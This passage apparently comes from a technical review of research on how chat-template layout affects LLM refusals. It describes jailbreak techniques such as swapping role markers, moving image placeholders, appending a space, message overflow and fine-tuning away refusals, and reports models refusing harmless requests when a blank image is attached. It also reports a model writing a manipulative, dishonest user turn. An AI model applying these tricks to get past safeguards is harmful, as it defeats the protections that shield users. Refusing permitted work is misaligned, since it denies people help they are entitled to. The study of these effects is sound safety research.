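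The match between the web text and the replies is only a correlation, but a training experiment supports part of the explanation. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna-7B on the same 1,000 ordinary conversations, but added a space before each reply in one copy's training data. When a space was appended to the prompt, the copy trained with spaces had an ASR of 23%, compared with 99% for the other, so the training restored most refusals. Punctuation marks still worked against the copy trained with spaces, so it had not become tolerant of stray characters in general.

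It also helps explain why Llama-2 was immune. Its first output token is normally a space, so the added space is what the model would have produced anyway.

An engineer writing a template by hand could easily add a space by mistake, and ordinary quality tests might not reveal it. The extra space lowered Mistral's score only slightly on a set of school maths problems.

### The tokens between the request and the reply

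Removing the markers and adding a space both change the tokens just before the reply. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) removed only the template tokens that follow the request, which correspond to e ⊕ b ⊕ r2. On AdvBench, this lowered the refusal rate from 100% to 85.3% for Llama-2, from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama-3 and from 98.0% to 81.3% for Qwen2.

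These losses are a large part of those Jiang and colleagues found when they removed every marker, which lowered refusal rates to 82.9% on Llama-2 and 34.6% on Llama-3. The set-ups may differ in other ways, but the closing tokens seem to have a large effect for so few tokens.

To find out why, Zhao and colleagues compared the model's internal states at the last token of the request and at the last token of the prompt. The states at the end of the request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model answered it. Those at the end of the prompt grouped mainly by whether the model refused.

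This grouping is only a correlation, so they also changed the states directly. They calculated a harmfulness direction by taking the difference between the average states on harmful and harmless requests at the end of the request. They then added a question to harmless requests about whether the prompt could cause harm. The model answered that it could when its states were pushed along the harmfulness direction, but still answered "No" when they were pushed along the refusal direction, a similar vector taken from the end of the prompt. This is causal evidence that the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately. A model could therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it if the template tokens that normally lead to a refusal are missing.

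Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, studied the same closing tokens, which they call the template region, in six models from the Gemma-2, Llama and Mistral families. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length and compared how attention from the prompt's final token was distributed. For harmful requests, attention tended to shift from the request to the template region. In Llama-3-8B, the average share on the request fell by 0.05 and the share on the template region rose by 0.045. In Llama-2, the share on the request fell by 0.178, but most of this went to the prompt's first token and only 0.025 to the template region.

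Attention alone cannot show that a model relies on these tokens, so Leong and colleagues used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. They processed the harmless request and stored its value vectors, the information that attention passes on from each token. Then they processed the harmful request and swapped in the stored vectors, either at the request's own tokens or in the template region. They measured the effect as

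IE = m(x | do(r = r′)) − m(x)

where x is the harmful prompt, r stands for its own value vectors and r′ for the stored ones. The notation do(r = r′) means that the experimenter sets r to r′. The function m estimates the model's tendency to comply from its last internal state before the reply. This is the natural place to look, because the reply begins there. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) likewise estimates the probability of refusal from the next-token probabilities at that position.

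Swapping the template region's vectors in a small number of attention heads substantially raised the tendency to comply, while swapping those at the request had little effect. For most models, the difference remained large as the researchers swapped vectors in more heads.

Because m is only an estimate, Leong and colleagues also patched the template region while the models wrote complete replies to harmful requests. The models then complied about as often as under three published jailbreaks, and the Llama-3 models complied more often. This is strong causal evidence, since neither the request nor the template changed. Still, patching transfers more than the harmlessness of the other request. One patched reply to a request for tips on bullying a child began with "A simple math problem!" before giving the tips, probably because patching had also transferred some of the harmless request's content.

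Jailbreaks also leave traces in this region. In Llama-3-8B, signs of harmfulness in the template region increased sharply through the middle layers when a jailbreak failed, and only modestly when one succeeded. This is a correlation, but it led to another intervention. At each token of the reply, Leong and colleagues applied the rule

x ← x + αd if x · d > λ

Here x is the internal state, d is a harmfulness vector taken from the template region, α sets the strength of the change and λ is a threshold. When the state resembles those produced by harmful requests, the rule strengthens the resemblance, which triggers a refusal. On Gemma-2-9B, the rule lowered the success rate of PAIR, an automated jailbreak, from 94.3% to 11.9%. On Llama-3-8B, it lowered PAIR's success rate from 56.6% to 16.2% and that of AmpleGCG, which generates adversarial character strings, from 29.6% to 3.1%.

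The reductions show that harmfulness signals from the template region can also produce refusals later in the reply. They are weaker evidence that dependence on this region caused the original failures, because adding such a signal might make any model refuse more. Leong and colleagues do not report how often the method makes models refuse harmless requests, so its effect on ordinary users is unknown.

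Their work may also explain why Llama-3 still refused under ChatML. In a small case study on Gemma-2-2B, they ended the request with a quotation mark and found that this ordinary token could carry the harmfulness signal much like the template tokens after it. The word pieces of an unfamiliar template might carry the signal too. They did not test this, and they caution that some safety-trained models may not have the weakness.

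### The first tokens of the reply

An overflow leaves the template region intact, so damage to that region cannot fully explain the overflow's effect. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of the reply. They call this shallow safety alignment.

They compared chat models from the Llama-2 and Gemma families with the base models that the developers had started from. At each position k in a harmful answer, they calculated

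D_KL(π_aligned(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k))

Here x is the request, y_<k is the answer up to that position, and each π gives one model's probabilities for the next token. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, meaning that once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would.

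Qi and colleagues tested how a reply's opening words affect safety, using 330 harmful requests and GPT-4 as the judge. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening reduced the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Llama-2's chat model began 96.1% of its replies to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A few words of refusal can therefore make a model with no safety training look safe, and safety training can pass ordinary tests by teaching a model little more than those words.

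The reverse intervention is a message overflow. The attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50% as Qi and colleagues gave the chat models more tokens of a harmful answer to continue. The overflow succeeds because it fills the positions where the refusal would have been. The extra space may work similarly, by making a number a more likely first token than the start of an apology.

Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse later in a reply. Human writers rarely write examples that begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is trained on replies it writes itself, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never writes enough of a harmful answer to be penalized. Qi and colleagues also trained models on examples that switch from a harmful opening to a refusal, which often made them more robust to overflow and related attacks.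 This supports a causal link between how far into the reply safety training reaches and how vulnerable the model is to these attacks.

Shallow alignment is also easy to undo. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2's chat model on 100 harmful examples, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates and to 87.9% after six. The changes were largest at the first few reply tokens.

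*Beyond Token Positions* (2026) reports a similar effect in diffusion language models, which fill in the tokens of a reply over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. It found that the tokens fixed in the earliest rounds have the most influence on safety, and that encouraging the model to fix refusal tokens early can make it safer. The tokens fixed first therefore seem to steer the reply even when the model can write later words before earlier ones.

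### Templates in later training

The template also affects how well refusals survive further training. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, examined this for knowledge distillation, in which a small student model learns from the token probabilities of a larger teacher. Their students were safety-trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B. One group trained on harmless instructions in the chat template, and another trained on harmless instructions in plain text. Both groups then answered harmful requests in the normal chat template.

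| Student and benchmark | ASR before distillation | After plain-text training | After chat-template training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.18% | 29.81% | 39.75% |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.04% | 19.18% | 51.36% |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.69% | 17.81% | 30.81% |

The same data did more damage when it was formatted in the layout that the models later used. Chat-template training also gave larger gains on ordinary instructions, so avoiding the template means losing some of those gains.

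The damage seems to depend more on the student and teacher both using the chat template than on either one using it. In Budathoki and colleagues' results, Gemma's ASR on SORRY-Bench was 18.33% when only the student used the template, 16.90% when only the teacher did, and 51.36% when both did. Budathoki and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the student's template, which does not fit these figures well. The combination may matter because a student learns less from a teacher whose prompts are in a different format.

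Repairs to a model's refusals can also depend on the template. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) tested methods for restoring refusals in models that had lost them through fine-tuning. Three existing methods still left ASRs of 40% to 70% when the repair and the harmful fine-tuning used different templates. With its recommended template, the paper's own method reduced the ASR to between 2.1% and 11.1% on three models, whichever template the attacker had used. It did worse with some other template combinations. An operator who fine-tunes a model and then restores its refusals therefore has to check them again in the layout the product uses.

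## Swapping the roles and moving the image

The template experiments described so far used text-only prompts. A multimodal prompt also contains an image placeholder, and Shayegani and colleagues tested moving it, with and without swapping the user and assistant markers. These changes, which they call Role-Modality Attacks, leave the wording of the request the same.

Most users of deployed systems cannot make such changes, as Shayegani and colleagues acknowledge, so the attacks matter most for open-weight models.

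### The eight layouts

Swapping the roles turns the normal prompt

b ⊕ r1 ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r2

into

b ⊕ r2 ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r1

The harmful request now appears in the assistant's turn, and the prompt ends with the user marker. The model therefore continues by writing the user's next message. Shayegani and colleagues combined each of the two role orders with four image states:

- **No image:** the prompt contains only text.
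- **Default:** the image comes at the start of the message, before the request.
- **End:** the image comes after the request, just before the final role marker.
- **Out:** the image comes after the final role marker, where the reply would normally begin.

The End layout differs slightly between models. In Phi-3.5-vision, the image follows the end-of-turn marker, so it belongs to neither turn. LLaVA-1.5's prompts have no such marker after the request, so the image is the last part of the user's message. An ordinary chat request can produce that order if the server's template keeps text and images in the caller's order.

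The tests used 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench, another public benchmark, on Qwen2-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Phi-3.5-vision. Replies were limited to 256 tokens. The table gives the AdvBench results with a photograph of firearms as the image. Each cell shows the ASR measured by string matching, then by the judge model, Llama-Guard-3-8B.

| Image | Roles | Qwen2-VL | LLaVA-1.5 | Phi-3.5-vision |
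|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | normal | 0.58% / 0.77% | 22.12% / 26.73% | 6.35% / 5.77% |
| None | swapped | 8.08% / 7.50% | 78.46% / 66.35% | 65.96% / 61.35% |
| Default | normal | 5.38% / 6.15% | 55.58% / 59.04% | 2.50% / 1.35% |
| Default | swapped | 24.42% / 25.96% | 82.31% / 69.23% | 70.58% / 55.58% |
| End | normal | 5.96% / 7.69% | 87.69% / 85.00% | 5.38% / 3.65% |
| End | swapped | 32.88% / 30.00% | 93.46% / 46.73% | 77.12% / 61.92% |
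| Out | normal | 37.31% / 31.73% | 91.15% / 66.73% | 68.65% / 50.96% |
| Out | swapped | 42.50% / 32.01% | 97.12% / 71.73% | 80.00% / 58.27% |

These figures come from the 2025 preprint, and all three models were available by 2024. A published summary of the ICLR 2026 version of Shayegani and colleagues' paper lists further tests on Qwen2.5, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, but gives no results for them. The rates in the table may not apply to newer or larger models.

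### Adding an image and moving it

A prompt with the image at the end differs from a text-only prompt both in having an image and in putting it in an unusual place. Comparing No image with Default isolates the effect of adding the image, and comparing Default with End isolates that of moving it.

Adding an image in the default position raised the ASR, measured by string matching, from 0.58% to 5.38% on Qwen2-VL and from 22.12% to 55.58% on LLaVA, but lowered it from 6.35% to 2.50% on Phi. Phi's drop was much larger on HarmBench, from 26.00% to 4.50%, and was similar when scored by the judge. Phi's safety training included datasets with images, so an image may have made the prompts look more like that training data, but the experiment does not test this. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) also finds that refusals depend on the interface used to attach an image.

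Moving the image from Default to End then raised Qwen2-VL's ASR only from 5.38% to 5.96%, or three more requests out of 520. Phi's rose from 2.50% to 5.38%. LLaVA's rose far more, from 55.58% to 87.69%, and the judge confirmed most of that increase. A tester who compared End with the text-only prompt, but not with Default, would wrongly attribute nearly all of Qwen2-VL's increase to the image's position.

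The Out layout sharply raised the ASR on all three models. Phi is the most informative case, because its ASR was 5.38% with the image just before the assistant marker and 68.65% with the image just after it. Distance from the request cannot explain the difference, because the image moved past only the marker and a line break.

A more likely explanation is that the image occupies the start of the reply, where safety training has its strongest effect. Adding a single space in that position got past refusals in several text-only models. The Out layout may work the same way, with image tokens taking the place of the space. Testing this would require a control with other meaningless content in the same position, which the eight layouts do not include.

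Shayegani and colleagues describe the results with a photograph of flowers as nearly identical. This is fair for the averages of Qwen2-VL and Phi, which changed by less than one percentage point. But LLaVA's average fell from 75.04% to 68.41%, and some layouts changed far more. With swapped roles and the image in the Out position, LLaVA's ASR by the judge was 71.73% for firearms and 45.58% for flowers. Testing with one image can therefore give a misleading result for a particular layout.

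Some of the variation comes from scoring. The swapped, text-only layout appears in both sets of results although it contains no image. Its ASR measured by string matching is identical in the two sets, but LLaVA's judge-scored ASR is 66.35% in one and 69.23% in the other. Differences of two or three points between layouts are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

### Whether the changes compound

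Shayegani and colleagues argue that the role swap and the image changes reinforce each other. Their main example is Qwen2-VL, whose ASR was 8.08% with only the role swap, 5.96% with only the image moved to the end, and 32.88% with both. Whether this shows reinforcement depends on how independent effects should be expected to combine.

The simplest prediction adds both increases to the baseline of 0.58%:

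0.58 + (8.08 − 0.58) + (5.96 − 0.58) = 13.46%

The observed 32.88% is well above this. However, adding percentages works poorly when rates can approach 100%. For LLaVA, it gives an impossible ASR of 144%.

An alternative is to combine the effects as odds, where the odds of a rate p are p / (1 − p). If the two changes act independently on this scale, each multiplies the baseline odds by a fixed factor:

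odds(both) = odds(swap) × odds(image) / odds(baseline)

For Qwen2-VL, swapping the roles multiplies the odds of a successful attack by about 15, and moving the image multiplies them by about 11. Applying both factors predicts an ASR of 48.8%, which is higher than the observed rate. The combined increase in ASR is still larger than the sum of the two separate increases.

The odds prediction is also fragile because the baseline consists of only three unrefused requests. With six, it would have been 32.3%, almost exactly the observed rate.

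This comparison also treats adding an image and moving it as a single change. Starting from the Default layout instead isolates the effect of position. The table below gives both predictions for Qwen2-VL on AdvBench and two combinations of the role swap with published jailbreaks.

| Combination | Scoring | Additive prediction | Odds prediction | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap, plus image added at the end | string | 13.5% | 48.8% | 32.88% |
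| Swap, plus image added at the end | judge | 14.4% | 46.5% | 30.00% |
| Swap, plus image moved to the end, firearms | string | 25.0% | 26.5% | 32.88% |
| Swap, plus image moved to the end, firearms | judge | 27.5% | 30.8% | 30.00% |
| Swap, plus image moved to the end, flowers | string | 23.7% | 27.5% | 35.19% |
| Swap, plus image moved to the end, flowers | judge | 38.3% | 44.9% | 35.38% |
| Swap, plus GCG | string | 21.5% | 71.1% | 82.12% |
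| Swap, plus GCG | judge | 21.9% | 65.2% | 85.58% |
| Swap, plus refusal suppression | string | 14.6% | 53.6% | 76.92% |
| Swap, plus refusal suppression | judge | 9.6% | 23.7% | 77.12% |

Under string matching, swapping the roles and moving the image together gives a higher rate than either scale predicts, for both photographs. This compounding disappears when the judge scores the replies, with the combined rate falling between the two predictions for firearms and below both for flowers. Moving the image under swapped roles therefore seems to produce more replies without a refusal phrase, but it doesn't clearly increase the number of harmful replies.

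The results for the other models are no more consistent. On Phi, the judge-scored ASR was 61.35% with the swap alone and 61.92% with the image also moved to the end, so moving the image added almost nothing. On LLaVA, normal roles with the image at the end gave the highest judge-scored ASR of any layout, 85.00%, and adding the swap lowered it to 46.73%.

The evidence of compounding is stronger for jailbreaks that change the text. GCG appends a computed string of characters to the request, and refusal suppression tells the model to avoid the usual refusal phrases. On Qwen2-VL, combining either one with the role swap produced a higher ASR than both predictions, by both scoring methods. GCG's ASR, as scored by the judge, was 15.19% without the swap and 85.58% with it.

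This does not hold for every jailbreak. Shayegani and colleagues added the role swap to eight published attacks on each of the three models. The swap raised the ASR in 20 of the 24 cases when measured by string matching, but in only 14 when measured by the judge. It also made some attacks much weaker on Qwen2-VL. For example, the ASR of "evil confidant", which asks the model to play a malicious character, fell from 18.27% to 1.35% by string matching.

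In their conference slides, Shayegani and colleagues report that combining other jailbreaks with Role-Modality Attacks raised Qwen2-VL's average ASR from 35.7% to 84.1%. In the preprint, the eight attacks also average 35.7% across both scoring methods, and adding only the role swap raises that average to 54.5%. The 84.1% figure probably includes combinations that also move the image, so it can't be attributed to the role swap alone.

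### Replies written as the user

Among the layouts in the AdvBench table, the two scoring methods disagree most on LLaVA with swapped roles and the image at the end, where string matching gives an ASR twice as high as the judge's. With normal roles and the same image position, string matching gives 87.69% and the judge gives 85.00%. The swap therefore slightly increased the share of replies without a refusal phrase but greatly reduced the share that the judge classified as harmful. HarmBench shows the same pattern, with the judge's ASR falling from 74.50% to 36.00%.

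The way a chat model learns the two roles may explain this. It learns to write an answer or a refusal after an assistant marker, and whatever a user might plausibly write next after a user marker, such as a follow-up question, a complaint or a new request. These user messages need not contain a refusal, so string matching counts them as successful attacks even when they don't supply what the previous message asked for.

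Some of the published replies are ambiguous. In one example, Shayegani and colleagues swapped the roles on Phi, moved the image, a photograph of firearms, to the end and asked for a fake news story meant to inflame racial tensions. The model did not refuse, but the dull article it invented, about a firearms ban with support "across all racial groups", did not fulfil the request. The subject probably came from the photograph.

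In another example, they swapped the roles, placed the image after the final marker, and asked Qwen2-VL for a review that manipulates customer ratings. It wrote an enthusiastic review of a gun shop as a customer. This could count as compliance, or as an ordinary user message prompted by the image. Neither scoring method can settle which it is without a clearer definition of success.

The swap also produces real harmful answers. The judge flagged most of Phi's replies to the swapped text-only prompts, so stray user messages cannot account for most of the effect. A model may treat the request as an instruction and carry it out even after a user marker, where its training included few examples of refusal.

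Shayegani and colleagues take this as support for their claim that the user role is unaligned. In their example conversation, Llama-3.1-8B wrote every message after an opening question about cheating on taxes. It kept refusing when writing as the assistant, but when writing as the user it complained that the assistant was "naive and strict", claimed to be annoyed and finally denied any intention to cheat.

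That behaviour is manipulative, but it also realistically imitates a user who wants something the assistant will not give. It shows that the model can write a persistent, dishonest user, but not that it would supply harmful information in that role. The ASR results are better evidence that it would.

Even these results do not isolate the user role as the cause. The swap changes both markers, so the request also appears in the assistant's turn, where instructions rarely appear. Changing only the final marker would separate the effect of writing as the user from that of putting the request in the wrong turn. Testing an unfamiliar role name would show how much of the increase any unusual layout would cause.

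The swap can also make refusals more common. On HarmBench without an image, it lowered Qwen2-VL's ASR from 17.50% to 7.00% by string matching and from 17.00% to 4.00% by the judge. Both methods show the drop, so it is unlikely to be a scoring artefact. With an image in the default position, the swap raised the string-matching ASR from 24.50% to 30.00%, while the judge's ASR fell slightly, from 21.00% to 20.00%. The effect of a swap therefore depends on the requests and the image as well as the model.

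String matching can miss harmful replies too. For a jailbreak that gives the model worked examples, Qwen2-VL's attack success rate with normal roles was 0.77% by string matching but 80.96% by the judge.

Swapping the roles and putting the image at the end made Phi much worse at distinguishing requests it should refuse from those it should answer. With normal roles and no image, Phi refused 93.65% of harmful AdvBench requests and 1.92% of ordinary instructions, as measured by string matching. With swapped roles and the image at the end, it refused 22.88% of the harmful requests and 15.00% of the ordinary ones.

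### The refusal direction

To study what happens inside the models, Shayegani and colleagues compared internal states at the final token of the prompt, just before the reply begins. They first estimated the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average states on harmful and on harmless requests:

r = mean of h(x) over harmful requests − mean of h(x) over harmless requests

Here h(x) is the internal state at the final token of prompt x. The vector r points from the average harmless state to the average harmful one, so −r points the other way. They calculated r separately at each layer, using 500 harmful requests from AdvBench and 500 harmless instructions from Alpaca.

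They then calculated an attack vector for each altered layout:

a = mean of [h(A(x)) − h(x)] over requests on which the attack succeeded

A(x) is the request x in the altered layout, and h(x) is the model's state when x is in a normal text-only prompt. The vector a therefore measures how far and in which direction the layout change moves the model's state.

Cosine similarity measures whether that movement points along the negative refusal direction:

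cos(a, −r) = a · (−r) / (‖a‖ ‖r‖)

Dividing the dot product of the two vectors by their lengths, ‖a‖ and ‖r‖, removes the effect of their size. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For all the altered layouts, the similarity was well above that of a random direction.

Cosine similarity ignores how far the state moves. Shayegani and colleagues therefore also used a projection coefficient:

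c = a · (−r) / ‖r‖²

A coefficient of 1 means that, along this direction, the attack moved the state by the full distance between the average harmful and harmless states. The two measures are related by

c = cos(a, −r) × ‖a‖ / ‖r‖

This equation shows why a combined attack can have a lower cosine similarity but a larger projection. Suppose one change gives a similarity of 0.6 and an attack vector as long as r, so the coefficient is 0.6. If adding a second change lowers the similarity to 0.5 but makes the attack vector twice as long as r, the coefficient rises to 1.0.

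On Qwen2-VL, combining the role swap with placing the image at the end gave a slightly lower cosine similarity in some layers than either change alone. However, the combined attack had a consistently larger projection, which approached 1 around layer 16, and a higher attack success rate (ASR). The length of the shift therefore seems to carry information beyond its direction.

The projection also distinguishes refusal suppression, whose ASR increased after the swap, from evil confidant, whose ASR decreased. The average cosine similarity fell by 0.05 for both, but the projection rose for refusal suppression, while for evil confidant it fell below that of the original attack from layer 14 onwards.

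This description of the successful attacks is useful, but it has limited explanatory power because the researchers calculated the attack vectors only from requests that the model did not refuse. The state at the final token strongly influences whether the reply begins with a refusal, so selecting these requests would tend to produce a shift away from refusal whatever the attack did. A fairer comparison would calculate the vector for every request and test whether a larger shift predicts success.

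Because of this selection, the vectors also cover different sets of requests. On Qwen2-VL, moving the image to the end succeeded on 31 requests, as judged by string matching, while the combination with swapped roles succeeded on 171. The larger average projection could be partly due to this difference in requests.

For evil confidant with the role swap, an ASR of 1.35% corresponds to only seven requests. These succeeded even though their average projection onto the refusal direction was weak, so a large shift along that direction does not seem necessary for an attack to succeed. The average over these seven also does not explain why the model refused nearly all the other requests.

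The altered layouts also change how the prompt ends. In the Out layout, it ends with image content instead of the assistant marker and its line break, and with swapped roles, it ends with the user marker. Some of the measured shift must come from comparing states in these different contexts. The random direction is a weak control for this, because almost any systematic change is likely to look less random than a random vector. A better control would be another layout change that does not affect refusals.

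The geometry does not establish Shayegani and colleagues' conclusion that the attacks make the models treat harmful requests as harmless. Zhao and colleagues found that text-only models represented harmfulness and refusal separately, and that the states at the end of the prompt mainly reflected refusal. A layout change could therefore weaken the refusal while leaving the model's representation of harm intact. Testing for this would require measuring the states at the end of the request as well as at the end of the prompt.

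A causal test would push the model's internal state back towards refusal in the altered layout and check whether the model refused again. It would also need to check that the model still answered ordinary requests, since a strong enough push could make it refuse everything. Without such a test, the movement along the refusal direction could either contribute to the attack's success or result from some other change that also prevents refusal.

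### How attention changes when the image moves

The order of attention is another possible explanation for the effect of image position. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured it in two newer open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B. They kept the image fixed, changed the request and padded the prompts to the same length, so any change in the image tokens' states had to come from the request.

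When the image came first, the image states did not change at all, as the causal mask requires. When the text came first, the largest change in an image state was 155.7. This number has no natural scale, so it does not show how important the change was.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether, when the image came first, the state of the final prompt token contained the information needed to judge the image and the request together. Each test group paired both a safe scene and a hazardous scene with two requests, one to describe the scene and one to act on it. Only the request to act on the hazardous scene was unsafe.

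A linear probe trained to rank the unsafe case first succeeded at an intermediate layer in 95.8% of groups on Qwen3-VL and 93.0% on SmolVLM2. A rule based on only the image or only the text could succeed in at most 50% of groups. Near the output, the probe's success fell to 83.1% on Qwen3-VL and 55.6% on SmolVLM2. Information that matters for safety can therefore be present in a model's middle layers but harder to read near the output.

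Most of this information did not depend on the model combining the image and text. Probes given the two states from separate runs, joined into one vector, succeeded in 93.0% and 85.9% of groups at the same intermediate layer. The experiment therefore does not show that attention between the image and the request creates the safety judgement. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the models' own replies were safe.

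The attention results suggest a plausible mechanism for the Role-Modality Attacks. The End layout prevents the request's tokens from attending to the image and puts a long block of image tokens before the reply. Either change could disrupt the signals that normally produce a refusal, but neither explains why LLaVA's ASR rose by 32 points while Qwen2-VL's barely changed.

Phi's results are also evidence against a simple version of this explanation. Its End layout puts the image between the end-of-turn marker and the assistant marker, interrupting the template tokens that carry refusal signals in some text-only models, yet its ASR reached only 5.38%. The effect of interrupting those tokens must depend on how each model learned to use them.

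Order also affects how models answer harmless questions. Wei, Liao and colleagues, in *Do Multimodal LLMs Understand Order?*, tested fourteen models on multiple-choice questions with images and found that the models' answers depended on the order of the image and text. A layout change that weakens refusals may therefore also affect a model's ordinary performance. However, attention order cannot explain the role swap's effect, because the swap raised the ASR on all three models tested on AdvBench even when the prompt contained no image.

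## Harmless variation that changes refusals

Changes in a prompt's structure also affect users who aren't attacking the model, and when the model makes a mistake with them, it often refuses a harmless request. Attaching an image is the most ordinary such change. In Shayegani and colleagues' tests, a photograph in the default position raised LLaVA's attack success rate and lowered Phi's, but those figures cover only harmful requests.

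*The Uncontrolled Variable*, published in September 2026, also measures how an attached image affects responses to harmless requests. Benchmarks of excessive refusal can easily miss this effect. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), for example, includes an image in every test and varies only the image's content, so it has no text-only version for comparison.

### A blank image on every request

The experiment sends each request twice with the same wording, once as text alone and once with a blank white image. The image file is identical for every request, so it carries no information about any particular one. The experiment adds no filters or other defences.

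The experiment used three sets of 100 harmless requests. The neutral set contains everyday instructions from AlpacaEval, a general benchmark. The borderline set comes from OR-Bench, which collects requests that sound harmful but are not. The topic-matched set contains the harmless requests in JailbreakBench, which cover the same topics as its harmful ones. GPT-5-mini judged whether each reply was a refusal. The table shows how often four hosted models refused these requests without the image, then with it.

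| Model | Neutral | Borderline | Topic-matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% | 3% → 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% | 4% → 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% | 11% → 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% | 11% → 18% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused borderline requests five times as often when they came with a blank picture, but its refusals of neutral requests did not change. The image seems to lower the level of apparent risk at which the model refuses, so it mostly affects requests that were already close to that level. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also became more cautious about neutral requests, while Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed on borderline requests.

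The researchers list the three sets from least to most sensitive, but on Claude and GPT-4o-mini the increase was larger for borderline requests than for topic-matched ones.

The original borderline sample covered only deception and harassment, because OR-Bench's file is sorted by category and the researchers had used the first 100 requests. To correct this, they repeated the test on the three affected models with 30 requests from each of the benchmark's ten categories. Refusal rates rose by 52.3 percentage points for Claude and 36.3 for GPT-4o-mini, both slightly more than before, and by 34.7 for Flash-Lite, compared with 23 before. Refusals rose in every category on every model, and 26 of the 30 increases remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Claude's refusal rate for harmless questions about deception rose from 6.7% to 86.7%.

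A provider's hidden moderation filter could cause all these effects, so the researchers also ran seven open models on their own server without one. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the blank image raised the refusal rate for borderline requests from 51% to 83%. Two repeats gave increases of 28 and 29 points. An effect as large as those in the hosted models can therefore occur without a filter.

None of the other six open models showed a change in benign refusals that stayed significant after correction. The refusal rate rose from 4% to 13% for Gemma-3-12B, from 72% to 80% for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 48% to 55% for InternVL3-8B. It fell from 10% to 2% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and barely changed for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Pixtral-12B. Of the three successive generations of Qwen models, only the newest has the large effect. New safety training might be responsible, but each release also changed the image encoder and the pre-training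 data.

The researchers ran most of their follow-up experiments on Qwen3-VL-8B because it had the largest effect in a scan of five open models. The repeats make a fluke unlikely, but the detailed findings from this model may not apply to others.

### Ruling out other explanations

The models might have been reacting to the canvas being blank, so the researchers repeated the borderline test with a line drawing of a rabbit. Claude refused 10% of requests without an image, 64% with the canvas and 58% with the rabbit. GPT-4o-mini refused 13%, 43% and 44%. The drawing affected Flash-Lite much more than the canvas did, with refusals rising from 11% without an image to 34% with the canvas and 63% with the rabbit. Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusal rate rose by 10 points with the drawing, but a similar rise in a later run was not significant, so the researchers treat this model as nearly unaffected.

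Flash-Lite's results with the rabbit image suggest that the kind of image matters too. To measure this, the researchers compared pairs of images that differed in one property. Both sides of each comparison included an image, so the presence of an image could not explain a difference in refusals. The last column counts the requests that the model refused with only one of the two images.

| Comparison | Model | Change in refusals (points) | Refused only with first / only with second |
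|---|---|---|---|
| Black canvas against white | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +22 | 22 / 0 |
| Typed caption against blank | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +30 | 31 / 1 |
| Typed caption against blank | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +28 | 30 / 2 |
| Typed caption against blank | GPT-4o-mini | +1 | 5 / 4 |
| Large canvas against small | Qwen3-VL-8B | +16 | 18 / 2 |

The caption described a mountain landscape and was unrelated to the requests. Three captions and three drawings gave similar increases on Claude and Flash-Lite, so the result does not depend on one unusual file. The size effect on Qwen3-VL-8B also held for white, grey and black canvases. The researchers could not repeat the colour comparison with different files, because two plain black canvases of the same size are the same file. GPT-4o-mini's results depended on whether an image was present but hardly at all on its properties, staying within a range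 of 8 points across ten images.

A larger canvas also takes up more tokens, and a model might refuse more often just because its input is longer. Qwen3-VL-8B turns the smallest, middle and largest test canvases into 64, 256 and 2,304 image tokens. The researchers matched these token counts with text by adding a harmless filler sentence 3, 13 or 110 times.

| Tokens added | Refusals with filler text | Refusals with blank canvas |
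|---|---|---|
| none | 54% | 54% |
| about 64 | 47% | 73% |
| about 260 | 50% | 76% |
| about 2,310 | 54% | 86% |

The largest version of the model refused 33 requests only with the canvas and one only with the filler. Length therefore cannot explain the effect on this model, but the test does not identify which property of the canvas does.

The words around an attachment are another possible cause. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the researchers added a system message that mentioned an image but was worded to be true whether or not the request included one. The model refused 51% of requests with neither the message nor the image, 59% with only the message, and 79% with both. When the message was present, adding the image never reversed a refusal. Most of the effect therefore comes from the attachment itself, though the test was too small to rule out a modest effect from mentioning it.

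Server software is harder to rule out. The researchers ran Gemma-3-12B with the same weights on Amazon's Bedrock service and on their own vLLM server. Without an image, the model refused 6% of borderline requests on Bedrock and 5% on vLLM. With a blank canvas, it refused 13% and 12%. The results agree well, but this is a weak test because the image has such a small effect on Gemma. The researchers wanted to use Qwen3-VL, but Bedrock offered only a version too large for their own hardware. For the closed models, it is still unknown how much the provider's software contributes.

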